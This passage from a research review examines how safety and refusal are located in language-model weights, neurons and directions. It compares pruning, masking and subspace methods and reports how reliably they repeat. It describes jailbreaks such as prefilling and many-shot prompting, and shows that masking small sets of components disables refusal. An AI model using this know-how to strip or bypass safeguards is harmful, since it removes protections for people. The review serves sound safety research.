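A control experiment gives some support for the scores. Removing a random 10% of the smaller model's weights pushed accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weakened its refusals. When Wei and colleagues instead removed the weights with the lowest refusal scores, accuracy held up and the model became slightly more resistant to attack. So low scores do identify weights that can be removed without weakening refusal. Finding these is easier than finding weights that matter only for refusal, because many low-scoring weights probably have little effect on any behaviour.

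### Newer models and other languages

*Who Transfers Safety?* provides newer evidence. Zhang and colleagues masked the attention neurons they had isolated in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and masked the same number of random neurons as a control. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply fulfilled the harmful purpose of the request, so gibberish should not have counted as a success. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the languages tested.

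| Model | Test prompts | Intact | Random neurons masked | Isolated neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 15.6% | 15.4% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 19.9% | 22.5% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench-x | 30.2% | 31.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | 31.5% | 34.3% | 67.5% |

The isolated neurons clearly matter to refusal in both models. On AdvBench-x, masking them cut Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 84% to 59%, whereas Llama 2 lost nearly all its refusals. Zhang and colleagues masked only a fraction of a per cent of the attention neurons and left the MLP alone, so the smaller effect in Qwen3-8B does not show that refusal is more robust in newer models. Their experiment confirms that subtraction leaves components that refusal depends on. They did not measure general ability after the masking, so it does not show that other abilities work without those components.

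For each of the other languages, the team also identified which of the isolated neurons had been isolated in English too. Masking only these shared neurons raised attack success rates by 6 to 12 percentage points, compared with 26 to 37 points for the full sets. The shared neurons' effect is between a sixth and just over a third of the full sets' effect, though Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable. The comparison is rough because only the full-set average includes English. The neurons outside the overlap seem to account for much of the full sets' effect.

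Another finding is hard to reconcile with their data. They report that models refuse less reliably in languages where the search isolates fewer neurons, and that English has more isolated neurons than languages with less training data. Yet in Llama 3.1 the overlap between target and reference sets was 94.8% for English and 91.0% for Bengali. If both sets contain the top 3% of neurons, English should have fewer isolated neurons than Bengali.

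### Searching again with different prompts

If the isolated components are a real part of the model, a search with different harmful prompts should find them again. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this for four published methods in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*. For each method, they used the original dataset and nine more of the same size drawn from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large public collection of questions and answers about harmful topics. They ran the search on all ten datasets and calculated a ten-way IoU, which is the number of components found in every resulting set divided by the number found in at least one. They then subtracted the same reference set from each of the ten sets and recalculated the IoU.

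| Method | Components | IoU of target sets | IoU of isolated sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP scores | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda scores | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Change in representation | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Size of weights added by safety training | Added weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover three or four models per method, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and several cut-offs for SNIP and Wanda. Zhao and colleagues devised the neuron method. The method in the last row trains a small set of extra weights for safety and keeps the largest. Its overlap is low, and was nearly zero in Mistral. This may be because training adds its own variation from one dataset to the next.

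The fourth method looks for a run of consecutive safety layers, and Li and colleagues could reproduce its rough location but not its exact boundary. With all ten datasets, the model began to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the same middle layers. To find where the run ends, the original method scales up the weights of more and more layers and counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refuses. The peak in refusals should mark the last safety layer. For Llama 2, the peaks fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, and the pattern changed with the questions. Some of the mismatch may come from how Li and colleagues counted refusals, because the original counting code was not available.

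Li and colleagues say that a fully reliable method should reach an IoU of exactly 1. They conclude that existing methods seem to find dataset-specific patterns instead of a universal safety mechanism. Whether 0.2 is low enough to support that conclusion depends on what a ten-way IoU measures.

### How strict a ten-way overlap is

A component counts towards the intersection only if all ten searches find it. Suppose there is a true set of safety components, and each search finds 90% of it, with independent errors, and fills the remaining places with components that no other search selects. Any two sets then share 81% of their members, but only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the true set appears in all ten. The wrong components also double the size of the union, so the ten-way IoU is 0.17, which is within the range for isolated sets chosen by SNIP.

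Chance, on the other hand, produces almost no ten-way overlap. If ten random sets each contain 5% of a model with seven billion weights, the expected number of weights common to all ten is

$$7 \times 10^9 \times 0.05^{10} \approx 0.0007.$$

An IoU of 0.15 is therefore very far above chance, even though it is well short of 1.

The ten-way figure also puts a floor under the agreement between pairs of sets. A component that appears in *m* of the ten sets is shared by $m(m-1)/2$ of the 45 possible pairs. For a given IoU, written *J*, the pairs agree least when every component outside the common core appears in the same number of sets. Working out the worst case for ten sets of equal size gives

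$$\text{average share in common} \geq \frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{20\sqrt{J}}{1+\sqrt{J}} - 1\right).$$

For isolated sets chosen by SNIP, an IoU of 0.15 means that two sets share at least 51% of their weights on average, and an IoU of 0.26 means at least 64%. Li and colleagues do not make this calculation, and the figures are approximate because isolated sets differ a little in size. Two searches with different prompts therefore agree on more than half of the weights, which is too much for the sets to be mainly patterns peculiar to each dataset, but too little to rely on a single search to locate the weights.

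The overlap between refusal and general ability in the smaller Llama 2 model was hard to judge without knowing how closely two samples of refusals agree, and the same floor helps to interpret it.

| Cut-off, smaller Llama 2 | Ten-way IoU for refusal | Average share between two refusal sets | Share between refusal and general sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.29 | At least 67% | 37% |
| Top 5% | 0.36 | At least 72% | 52% |

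The refusal sets resemble one another more than they resemble the set for general ability, so SNIP detects a difference between the two kinds of data. Part of this gap in similarity could be due to the prompts, since both samples in 36 of the 45 pairs come from the same collection, while the general instructions come from a different one.

### Why subtraction lowers the overlap

The IoU fell for every method after subtraction, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that safety and general ability are entangled. The fall does show that the target and reference sets overlap, but it would happen even if every search were as accurate as before, because the components found in all ten searches tend to be the ones that matter for any text, and subtraction removes those.

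Suppose that ten target sets have 60 weights in common and 150 in their union, so the IoU is 0.40. The reference set contains 40 of the 60 common weights but only 20 of the other 90. After subtraction, 20 common weights remain out of 90 in the union, and the IoU is 0.22. The searches have not changed, and subtraction has simply removed more of the stable weights than of the unstable ones. In general, if the reference set covers a share *c* of the common weights and a share *u* of the union, then

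$$J_{\text{after}} = J_{\text{before}} \times \frac{1-c}{1-u},$$

so the IoU falls whenever *c* is larger than *u*.

The lower figure is the correct measure of how repeatable the isolated sets are. The fall also shows that much of the agreement between the original target sets had nothing to do with refusal. Wanda is a good example because its scores change little from one kind of English text to another. In the smaller Llama 2 model, with all cut-offs at 1%, Wanda's IoU fell from 0.57 to 0.31, while SNIP's fell from 0.29 to 0.20.

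High repeatability can be a bad sign. If researchers ranked weights by size alone, every search would return the same set whatever the prompts, and the IoU would be 1. Subtracting a reference set chosen in the same way would then leave nothing. A useful method has to find the same components across different sets of harmful prompts, and different components when the prompts are harmless.

### The influence of source and topic

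Random error in the scores would lower the overlap even if all the prompts came from one source, but two results from Li and colleagues suggest that the source also matters. In one, they added datasets one at a time to the neuron search in Llama 3. When they began with the original dataset and then added the nine samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, the IoU of the isolated sets seemed to settle, and the last sample lowered it by only 3.3%. When they added the original dataset last, the IoU fell by 23.7%. The nine samples have almost identical average meanings, as measured by a text-embedding model, and the original dataset differs slightly. Repeating a search on samples from one collection can therefore make the result look more general than it is.

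They also tested whether datasets with similar meanings led to similar isolated sets, using datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking. For SNIP and Wanda, the correlations were between 0.51 and 0.77. For neurons, with twelve kinds of harm, they were at most 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because five datasets give only ten pairs, and each dataset appears in four of them. For SNIP in the smaller Llama 2 model, a correlation as strong as the one observed would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Still, a positive correlation is what one would expect if some of the isolated weights handle the subject of a request and not the refusal.

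Chen and colleagues, who compare a model before and after safety training, found much greater stability. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the sets of top-scoring neurons overlapped by more than 95%. This is far above chance, since the 20,000 neurons they select are 5.7% of the total in Llama 2. The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues tested whether randomness in training changes the result, while Li and colleagues tested whether the prompts do.

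Chen and colleagues selected neurons using several kinds of prompts, then compared the neurons' effects instead of the membership of each set. To measure the effects, they copied the neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the earlier one. Neurons found with similar kinds of prompts had similar effects on safety, and the effects were strongest on safety-related requests. For anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour, repeatable effects matter more than repeatable membership, because two sets can differ in many neurons and still have the same effect. However, the neurons are not specific to refusal, since many of them also change when a model learns to be helpful.

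### When methods disagree

Different methods also locate safety in different parts of the network. The neurons that Chen and colleagues found are mostly in the later layers of Llama 2 and Mistral, but in the first and last layers of Gemma. The probes that Wei and colleagues trained were most accurate in the middle layers. Orgad and colleagues report that refusal depends on a short run of consecutive layers. These methods measure different things. A probe shows where the model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, a comparison of activations shows what safety training changed, and an ablation shows what refusal requires. A model could detect harm in its middle layers and generate the wording of the refusal in later ones.

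Li and colleagues suggest that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods can't find it reliably. Their data are evidence against a sharply bounded region that the searches would find with any dataset. But they measured only which components the searches selected. They did not remove each of the ten sets and compare the effects, and they present their work as a test of consistency that does not dispute earlier evidence of effectiveness.

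Noisy scores must explain part of the variation, because each SNIP search used only 128 examples and many weights have scores so close to the cut-off that a different sample would move them across it. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for neurons. If it were, larger samples would bring the IoU close to 1 whatever collection they came from, but the IoU fell after the original dataset was added.

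Refusal may also have several weak points. The model has to recognise harm, favour declining over answering, and produce the words, and breaking any of these steps could end the refusal. Two searches could then find different weights and both be right. Backup routes may make the findings vary further. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates such routes, because freezing high-scoring weights did not stop fine-tuning from undoing refusals.

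The evidence best fits a stable core of components plus others that vary with the prompts, a possibility that Li and colleagues also mention. An experiment could test this by removing only the components that all ten searches found, then removing only those that varied. If removing the core alone ended refusals, the variation would be mostly noise. If removing only the varying components ended them, there would be several targets. *Who Transfers Safety?* comes closest to this test so far, and its shared neurons accounted for only part of the effect. However, those neurons were shared across searches in different languages, and some of the neurons outside that core may be needed to refuse in one language but not another.

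## Components that safety shares with general ability

In the smaller Llama 2 model, about half of the weights in the top 5% for refusal are also in the top 5% for general instructions. Some overlap is expected because a refusal, like any other reply, draws on comprehension, world knowledge and fluent writing.

The two behaviours could share components in at least three ways that would produce the same overlap figure, and subtraction has a different effect in each case.

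### Three kinds of sharing

In the simplest arrangement, refusal and other behaviours share early components that process the request. The output of these components feeds both those that produce refusals and those that produce helpful answers. The shared components rank high on both lists, so subtraction discards them and leaves the ones used only for refusal. The method was designed for this case. Although the isolated set is not the whole refusal mechanism, removing it stops refusals without impairing the model's ability to process requests. The same applies to a shared final stage, such as wording the reply.

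A single neuron can contribute to both answering and refusing, at different activation levels. Its activation might be 0.2 when the model answers a request and 0.9 when it refuses. Setting it to zero disrupts both behaviours, so it ranks high on both the safety list and the general-ability list, and subtracting one list from the other discards it. If refusal depends mainly on neurons like this, the isolated set misses most of the mechanism, and removing that set has little effect on refusal.

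Two functions can also be spread over the same weights. Suppose 1,000 weights each carry about 0.1% of refusal and 0.1% of general ability, and small random differences decide which 500 rank highest for each function. About 250 weights in the target set will then fall outside the reference set. Removing them takes away roughly a quarter of both refusal and general ability, so subtraction returns a set that is specific to neither. Directions may still separate the two functions, as they did for the two neurons whose sum controlled refusal and whose difference controlled general ability.

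Some evidence suggests that safety and general ability share an early stage of processing. Yan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen3-4B and found that harmful and harmless requests were clearly distinguishable across its layers. When the model replied without reasoning first, refusals became distinguishable from compliance mainly in later layers. This is consistent with the model processing the request first and determining its response later. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes a small set of safety neurons located mostly in early self-attention layers. Some of those neurons may therefore contribute more to interpreting requests than to refusing them.

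### The same neurons at different levels

The clearest demonstration that one neuron can serve several purposes at different activation levels comes from work on harmless topics. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) studied how models represent categories such as sports news and business news, using "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the token vector. In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, whereas random sets of that size would share 30% of their members. But a neuron's activations formed a bell curve for each category, and these curves often had different centres.

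They therefore tried masking a neuron only when its activation fell within the range typical of one category, defined as within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. On encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, masking whole neurons in GPT-2 cut accuracy by 0.81 on the target category and 0.15 on the others, while masking only these ranges cut it by 0.78 and 0.015.

The method worked much less well in Llama 3.2, where masking ranges still lowered accuracy on the other categories by 0.66, compared with 0.91 for whole neurons. A likely reason is that ranges separate the bell curves only when they are far apart. If two curves of equal width have centres two standard deviations apart, a range extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of one centre also includes 69% of the other category's activations. If the centres are four standard deviations apart, it includes 7%. Haider and colleagues also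 found some neurons whose curves overlapped completely, and more overlap in early layers than in later ones.

Chen and colleagues found something similar for safety. Copying the activations of their 20,000 top-scoring neurons had restored over 90% of the safety gain. To find out what else these neurons do, the team trained separate copies of each model on seven collections of human preferences: two about safety, two about helpfulness, two about reasoning, and one about extracting information from text. They then ranked neurons by how much each kind of training changed their activations.

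In Llama 2, the rankings for safety and helpfulness correlated strongly with each other and much more weakly with the other rankings. The results for Mistral were similar. Gemma's ranking for one of the safety collections was anomalous, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small size of that collection.

About 15,000 neurons were on both the harmlessness list and the helpfulness list. If each list has 20,000 neurons, as in the team's other experiments, the lists share 75% of their neurons and have a Jaccard index of 0.6. Two random lists of 20,000 Llama 2 neurons would share only about 1,100.

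To test what the shared neurons do, the team next replaced their activations in the copy trained to be harmless with those from the copy trained to be helpful, then did the reverse. One scoring model rated how harmful the replies were, and another rated how helpful they were.

| Model | Activations copied | Change in harm score | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | From helpful to harmless copy | +9.7 | +9.3 |
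| Llama 2 | From harmless to helpful copy | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral | From helpful to harmless copy | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral | From harmless to helpful copy | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma | From helpful to harmless copy | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma | From harmless to helpful copy | −8.3 | −2.9 |

These are large effects. Safety training had lowered Llama 2's harm score from −2.4 to −11.8, so a rise of 9.7 more than cancels that reduction. The rise in Mistral also exceeds the reduction from its safety training, and the rise in Gemma is about half of Gemma's reduction.

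Chen and colleagues conclude that safety and helpfulness need different activations from the same neurons. They suggest that this explains the alignment tax, the loss of helpfulness that often accompanies safety training. The 2025 version of their paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, keeps both claims.

Other results from the same study suggest that these neurons have general uses. Each neuron promotes certain words when active, but those promoted by the top safety neurons have no obvious connection with safety. One neuron promotes words about food, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets. Copying in the safety-trained activations also did little harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by at most 0.5 from starting values between 4.9 and 7.5.

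The evidence for a link to the alignment tax is weaker than the evidence for shared neurons, because the team measured helpfulness on BeaverTails, a collection of questions used to test whether models give harmful answers. A refusal is unhelpful for almost any question, so a model that refuses more of these will score lower on helpfulness even if it is just as good at ordinary tasks, such as writing recipes and cover letters. The training technique may also have influenced the result. It could only rescale activations, so any difference between the harmless and helpful copies had to be a difference in activation levels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights, is unknown.

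*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, similarly cautions that the size of the tax depends on how developers train the model and what they measure. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

Shared neurons are a serious problem for set difference, whatever the size of the alignment tax. Subtracting the helpfulness neurons would discard about 15,000 of the 20,000 safety neurons. Yet in two of the three models, changing only those 15,000 cancelled everything that safety training had added. The remaining 5,000 would look specific to safety, but they could hardly be the main mechanism. Subtraction keeps or discards whole neurons, so it cannot keep the activation level a neuron has for refusals while discarding the level it has for helpful answers.

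### Directions in training updates

Directions in a model's weights might isolate safety better than single neurons, which may be too coarse. Several proposed defences assume that safety training moves the weights along a few directions, which developers could then protect. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

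They subtracted the weights of each base model, which was trained only to predict text, from those of its aligned version, which also had chat and safety training. For each weight matrix, a singular value decomposition of the difference gives the directions in which the added training changed the matrix most. The top *k* directions span the supposed safety subspace, and a matrix $P_k$ projects onto it.

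The team then fine-tuned the aligned model on useful data, 20,000 mathematics problems, or on harmful data, 4,000 harmful questions with answers. Each round of fine-tuning changes the weights by some update Δ, which they split into two parts:

$$\Delta = P_k\,\Delta + (I - P_k)\,\Delta.$$

Each part of the two updates was added separately to the aligned model, and the resulting model was tested. If the subspace were specific to safety, the part of the harmful update inside it would cause most of the harm, while the part of the mathematics update inside it would improve mathematical ability only a little.

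The controls replaced the top directions with random ones, drawn either from the same decomposition or from the decomposition of a random matrix. The table shows the results for Llama 2 from keeping only the part inside the subspace. Accuracy was measured on a school mathematics test after fine-tuning on the useful data, and harmfulness was scored from 1 to 5 after fine-tuning on the harmful data. The random directions in the table come from a random matrix.

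| Share of directions kept | Accuracy, top | Accuracy, random | Harmfulness, top | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 2.61 | 2.15 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.90 | 2.57 |
| All (full update) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.41 | 3.41 |

Accuracy and harmfulness rise together as more of the update's directions are restored. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are simply those along which any change has a large effect, whether the training data are useful or harmful.

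In Llama 2, the top directions seem to matter more to harmfulness than to mathematical accuracy. The top quarter of the directions gives 36% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. For accuracy, the figures are 40% and 30%, a gap of only 0.01 in the original scores, which could be chance. The smaller Llama 3.2 model fits the paper's account better, because its top quarter produced about twice the effect of random directions on both measures.

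They also fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, to test whether projecting the supposed safety subspace out of the update could filter out the harm. The projection could not isolate the harm, as harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, without reducing harmfulness any faster. In two Qwen models, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed stable throughout and refusals of harmless questions stayed rare, so a general breakdown does not explain these results.

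Ponkshe and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on having the right alignment directions. They measured the overlap between the main directions of each pair of updates. Alignment increases safety and harmful fine-tuning reduces it, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should share many directions. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most.

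This is good evidence that developers can't find a safety subspace by looking at where training changed the weights most. It is weaker evidence against subtraction, because the projection experiments never subtracted anything for general ability. Their top alignment directions correspond to a target set before the reference set is removed. Wei and colleagues' top safety directions were also largely general before the team projected out utility.

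The alignment update also includes everything else that chat training teaches, such as following instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to avoid this by training base models only on safe replies to the BeaverTails questions. But the Llama 2 model trained this way still had a harmfulness score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's own chat version. It had learned so little safety that its update is poorly suited to finding a safety subspace.

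### Why one direction can still control refusal

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations strongly affects whether it refuses. Later work complicates that finding but does not overturn it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* showed that recognising harm has its own direction, and a post by the same team adds that a model may internally represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the model starts its reply.

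The findings can all be true because weights, activation directions and directions in training updates are different objects. An activation direction describes the token vectors that pass through the model as it processes a prompt, while a direction in a training update describes how a matrix changed between two versions of the model.

An important activation direction can account for very little of an update. Suppose training shifts a layer's output by 10 along a general direction and by 1 along a refusal direction at right angles to it. The general direction accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the squared size of the shift, so a decomposition ranks it first. Keeping only that direction preserves nearly all of the update but removes its effect on refusal. The decomposition ranks directions by how far training moved the output, but even a small movement has a large effect if later layers are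 sensitive to it.

Examining weights one at a time can also miss the direction that controls refusal. If the direction is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, zeroing one removes only 1/4,096 of its squared length, or about 0.02%, which would barely affect refusal. The direction can therefore control the behaviour even though no single coordinate is important. For the same reason, removing a direction changes many weights slightly, while removing an isolated set of weights changes a few by a large amount.

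Shifting activations along a direction can control refusal at certain layers of one particular model. Ponkshe and colleagues similarly argue that this does not show that the direction serves only safety, or that it will still work after further training. The same direction could also be needed for harmless tasks.

They also looked for a safety subspace in the activations by comparing the main directions of activity for mathematics problems with those for two collections of harmful text. The two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics. However, this comparison also ranks directions by size, so it could miss a narrow refusal direction, like the update comparison. It shows that harmful and harmless text produce broadly similar activity, as expected if the model uses the same comprehension for both.

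*EvalSafetyGap* similarly argues that localised components are evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular in the models tested, but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to an otherwise complete model.

### How training in mathematics can weaken refusal

If safety and other abilities share components, then improving one of those abilities could damage safety. Yan and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning eight models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems with worked solutions. The rate of harmful replies rose by about five percentage points on average, although the training data contained nothing harmful.

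Any fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the team built a control from the same word problems. They kept the stories but replaced the mathematical questions with ones that a model could answer by copying a phrase. For example, a question about how many hair clips a girl sold became a question about what she sold. Training on these questions lowered the rate of harmful replies by 0.05 points on average, while training on the original problems raised it by 5.27 points.

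The models vary widely around that average. In the two Mistral models, copying alone raised the rate by 7 and 13 points, so much of the damage there came from fine-tuning in general. Still, in all eight models the mathematics raised the rate more than copying did, by 3 to 11 points. A gap this consistent is unlikely to be luck, but it may not be entirely due to reasoning, because the copied answers are also much shorter than the worked solutions.

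To see what happened inside the models, Yan and colleagues returned to their safety-critical neurons, the ones whose activation rose when they reworded a request to make the model refuse. They measured how far activations on harmful requests shrank during mathematics training ($\delta_{\text{safe}}$) and how far activations on mathematics problems grew ($\delta_{\text{maths}}$), and combined the two:

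$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{maths}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}} + \delta_{\text{maths}}}.$$

This harmonic mean, which Yan and colleagues call the reciprocal activation shift, is large only if both changes are large. A high value should indicate that neurons used for safety are being repurposed for mathematics. They report that training disturbed the safety-critical neurons more than random ones. During training, the measure also correlated with the rise in harmful replies, at an average of 0.65 across four models. For random neurons, the correlation was 0.06.

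There are two reasons to doubt that this shows direct competition for neurons. First, the formulas for both shifts give more weight to strongly active neurons, which makes random neurons an even less fair control here than in the ablation experiment. Second, taken alone, growth on mathematics had an average correlation of 0.54 with harmful replies, while shrinkage on harmful requests had an average of only 0.08. If neurons were switching from safety to mathematics, shrinkage should be a much better predictor.

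The ablation results are more direct evidence of sharing, because zeroing the safety-critical neurons hurt performance on mathematics more than zeroing random ones did. Chen and colleagues found only weak correlations between their rankings of neurons for safety and for reasoning. But they ranked neurons by how much preference training changed each one, and a neuron can be necessary for arithmetic without changing when a model learns to prefer better-reasoned answers.

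Training a general ability need not damage safety, even when the two share components. Yan and colleagues also trained the eight models on two edited versions of a set of longer worked solutions. One version contained lazy habits of reasoning, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, and the other had these habits removed. Training on the version with lazy habits raised the rate of harmful replies in all eight models, by an average of 13 points in the four with a standard design and 17 in the four that use only part of their network for each token. After training on the cleaned version, five of the eight gave fewer harmful replies than before.

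## Which behaviours can be separated, and what decides it

Researchers can remove some behaviours from a model with almost no effect on its other abilities, but removing others damages seemingly unrelated abilities. To compare behaviours, they need a measure of separability, which they cannot get from a single removal.

### Separability as a trade-off curve

A single removal of weights can't show whether a model's harmfulness is separable from its general ability. Suppose that removing some weights halves the model's harmfulness score and lowers its accuracy on general questions by 0.05. If removing a few more would cut harmfulness by 95% in total and lower accuracy by 0.06 in total, the two are nearly separate. If a 95% cut would instead lower accuracy by about 0.10, the two are declining in proportion, and the removal is simply making the model worse.

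Orgad and colleagues therefore treat separability as a property of the whole trade-off. They ran the subtraction with many values of *p* and *q* and measured harmfulness *H* and utility *U* after each removal. Written as a formula, the figure they report for a utility budget *b* is

$$R(b) = \max_{(p,q)\,:\;U_0 - U(p,q)\,\le\, b} \; \frac{H_0 - H(p,q)}{H_0},$$

where $H_0$ and $U_0$ are the scores of the intact model. This is the largest reduction in harmfulness available for a loss of at most *b*. If the behaviours are separable, *R* rises steeply and approaches 1 while *b* is still small. If they are entangled, *R* grows roughly in proportion to *b*.

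Comparing two models at one setting can also mislead, because the same *p* and *q* can remove too little from one model and too much from another. The comparison may then show only that the two models are at different points on their curves. Shapira and colleagues replace *q* with *n*, the total number of weights to remove, so increasing *n* with *p* fixed traces one curve directly. Pochinkov and Schoots had drawn similar curves in 2024 by removing neurons from several older models in 50 steps.

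The values of *R* are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the best of many settings, measured on the same prompts used to compare them. These curves also measure utility narrowly, as accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers from memory.

### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues studied the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. They used signed scores to find the weights that support harmful answers, set aside those that also matter for ordinary instructions, and removed the others from the model. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

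A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, so the tests relied on jailbreaks. In prefilling, for example, the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. The table gives StrongREJECT scores for three other attacks before and after the removal.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation plus role-play instructions | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
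| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| Prompt containing 256 examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Most of these reductions are large, but the removal worked less well in some tests. When the prompt contained 16 examples of compliance instead of 256, Llama's score rose slightly, from 0.218 before the removal to 0.245 after it. The hardest test combined prefilling with the removal of refusal itself. In that test, the removal being tested lowered Llama's score on held-out requests only from 0.67 to 0.35. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.13 afterward, and the larger one scored 0.46.

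That last figure is surprising. On the AdvBench prompts used to choose settings, a removal within a budget of 0.05 cut the larger Qwen model's score by 90.8%, to about 0.06. The held-out test used different requests and opening words, and the settings may have differed too. Still, the gap suggests that some of the apparent separability is specific to the prompts used in the search.

General ability declined modestly. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in the smaller Qwen model. On the six benchmarks that Wei and colleagues used, average accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.58 in Llama and from 0.66 to 0.62 in Qwen. Llama thus lost about 20% of its accuracy above chance, and Qwen lost about 14%. Llama 2 had lost 34%, along with nearly all its refusals.

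Weights identified using one type of harm also affected others. Orgad and colleagues scored weights using only malware requests, excluding requests that also involved the type of harm they were testing. Removing those weights sharply reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while those for harmful answers and trivia answers had almost no overlap.

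They conclude that different harmful answers depend partly on the same components, but it is less clear what those components do. All the answers used for scoring came from jailbroken models, so they were both harmful and answers the model would normally refuse to give. Weights that help a model comply when refusal is likely would transfer between types of harm just as well as weights that produce harmful content.

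The two controls removed either random weights of matching size or the weights ranked just below the cut. Removing the random weights changed neither general ability nor harmfulness.

The next-ranked weights did nearly as well as the top-ranked ones against prefilling alone, but left much more harmful ability in place when refusal had been removed too. In Llama, they also did more damage to instruction following. In the Qwen models, they did less damage to general ability but had a much smaller effect on harmfulness.

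The removal did not erase the models' knowledge. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, although some of the new answers had the layout of a harmful reply but no usable content.

### Refusing and answering

Removing two sets of weights from Llama showed a double dissociation between refusing requests and producing harmful answers. Removing the weights for harmful answers cut the harmfulness score with prefilling from 0.55 to 0.04, while refusals of direct requests rose from 85% to 99%. Removing the weights for refusal cut refusals to 6%, and the model then answered harmful requests with a harmfulness score of 0.73.

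These figures alone are weaker evidence than they appear. A model faced with a direct request mostly either refuses or complies, so anything that reduces one tends to increase the other. The combined removal is more convincing because the models stopped refusing but still often failed to produce a usable answer, which a single scale from refusal to compliance cannot explain.

Refusal also seems to be concentrated in fewer layers than the production of harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues took the full set of weights for each ability, removed only those within a run of consecutive layers, and looked for the shortest run that had nearly the same effect as removing them all. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of each model's layers. For harmful answers, Llama required 16 of its 32 layers, and in the Qwen models no run of half the layers was enough. They compare refusal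 to a gate at one point in the computation, with the production of harmful answers spread more widely behind it.

However, the layer search used the much larger refusal set that Wei and colleagues' method selects. Even a few layers of that set probably contain hundreds of times as many weights as the whole set for harmful answers. A large set may include many redundant weights, so a fraction of it is enough, while nearly every weight in a very small set may be necessary. Showing that refusal is more localised would require a search that uses sets of similar size.

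### Failures and side effects

The same method failed on factual recall. Orgad and colleagues scored weights using the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions, then tried a range of set sizes as before. In all three models, factual accuracy and harmful ability fell together, roughly linearly. They argue that because the method can fail, its success with harmful answers reveals something about how the models are organised.

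This control is not fully symmetrical. A model that loses factual knowledge should also get worse at harmful answers, because they score highly only if they are specific, which usually requires facts. But a model doesn't need to be able to write harmful instructions to answer trivia questions. The reference data may also have made recall hard to isolate, because general instructions include many factual questions, so the subtraction would have protected many of the weights that recall depends on.

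Orgad and colleagues could not separate factual recall from harmful answers using set difference, but another method does separate it from some abilities. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's weights into components according to how sharply the loss curves along each one. Removing the low-curvature components consistently damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts from memory, but spared fact retrieval from text in the prompt and logical reasoning.

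Harm recognition also could not be separated in Llama, where every setting that removed the ability to say whether a request was harmful caused wider damage. As the removals grew, harm detection, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together, and all three collapsed at the largest sizes.

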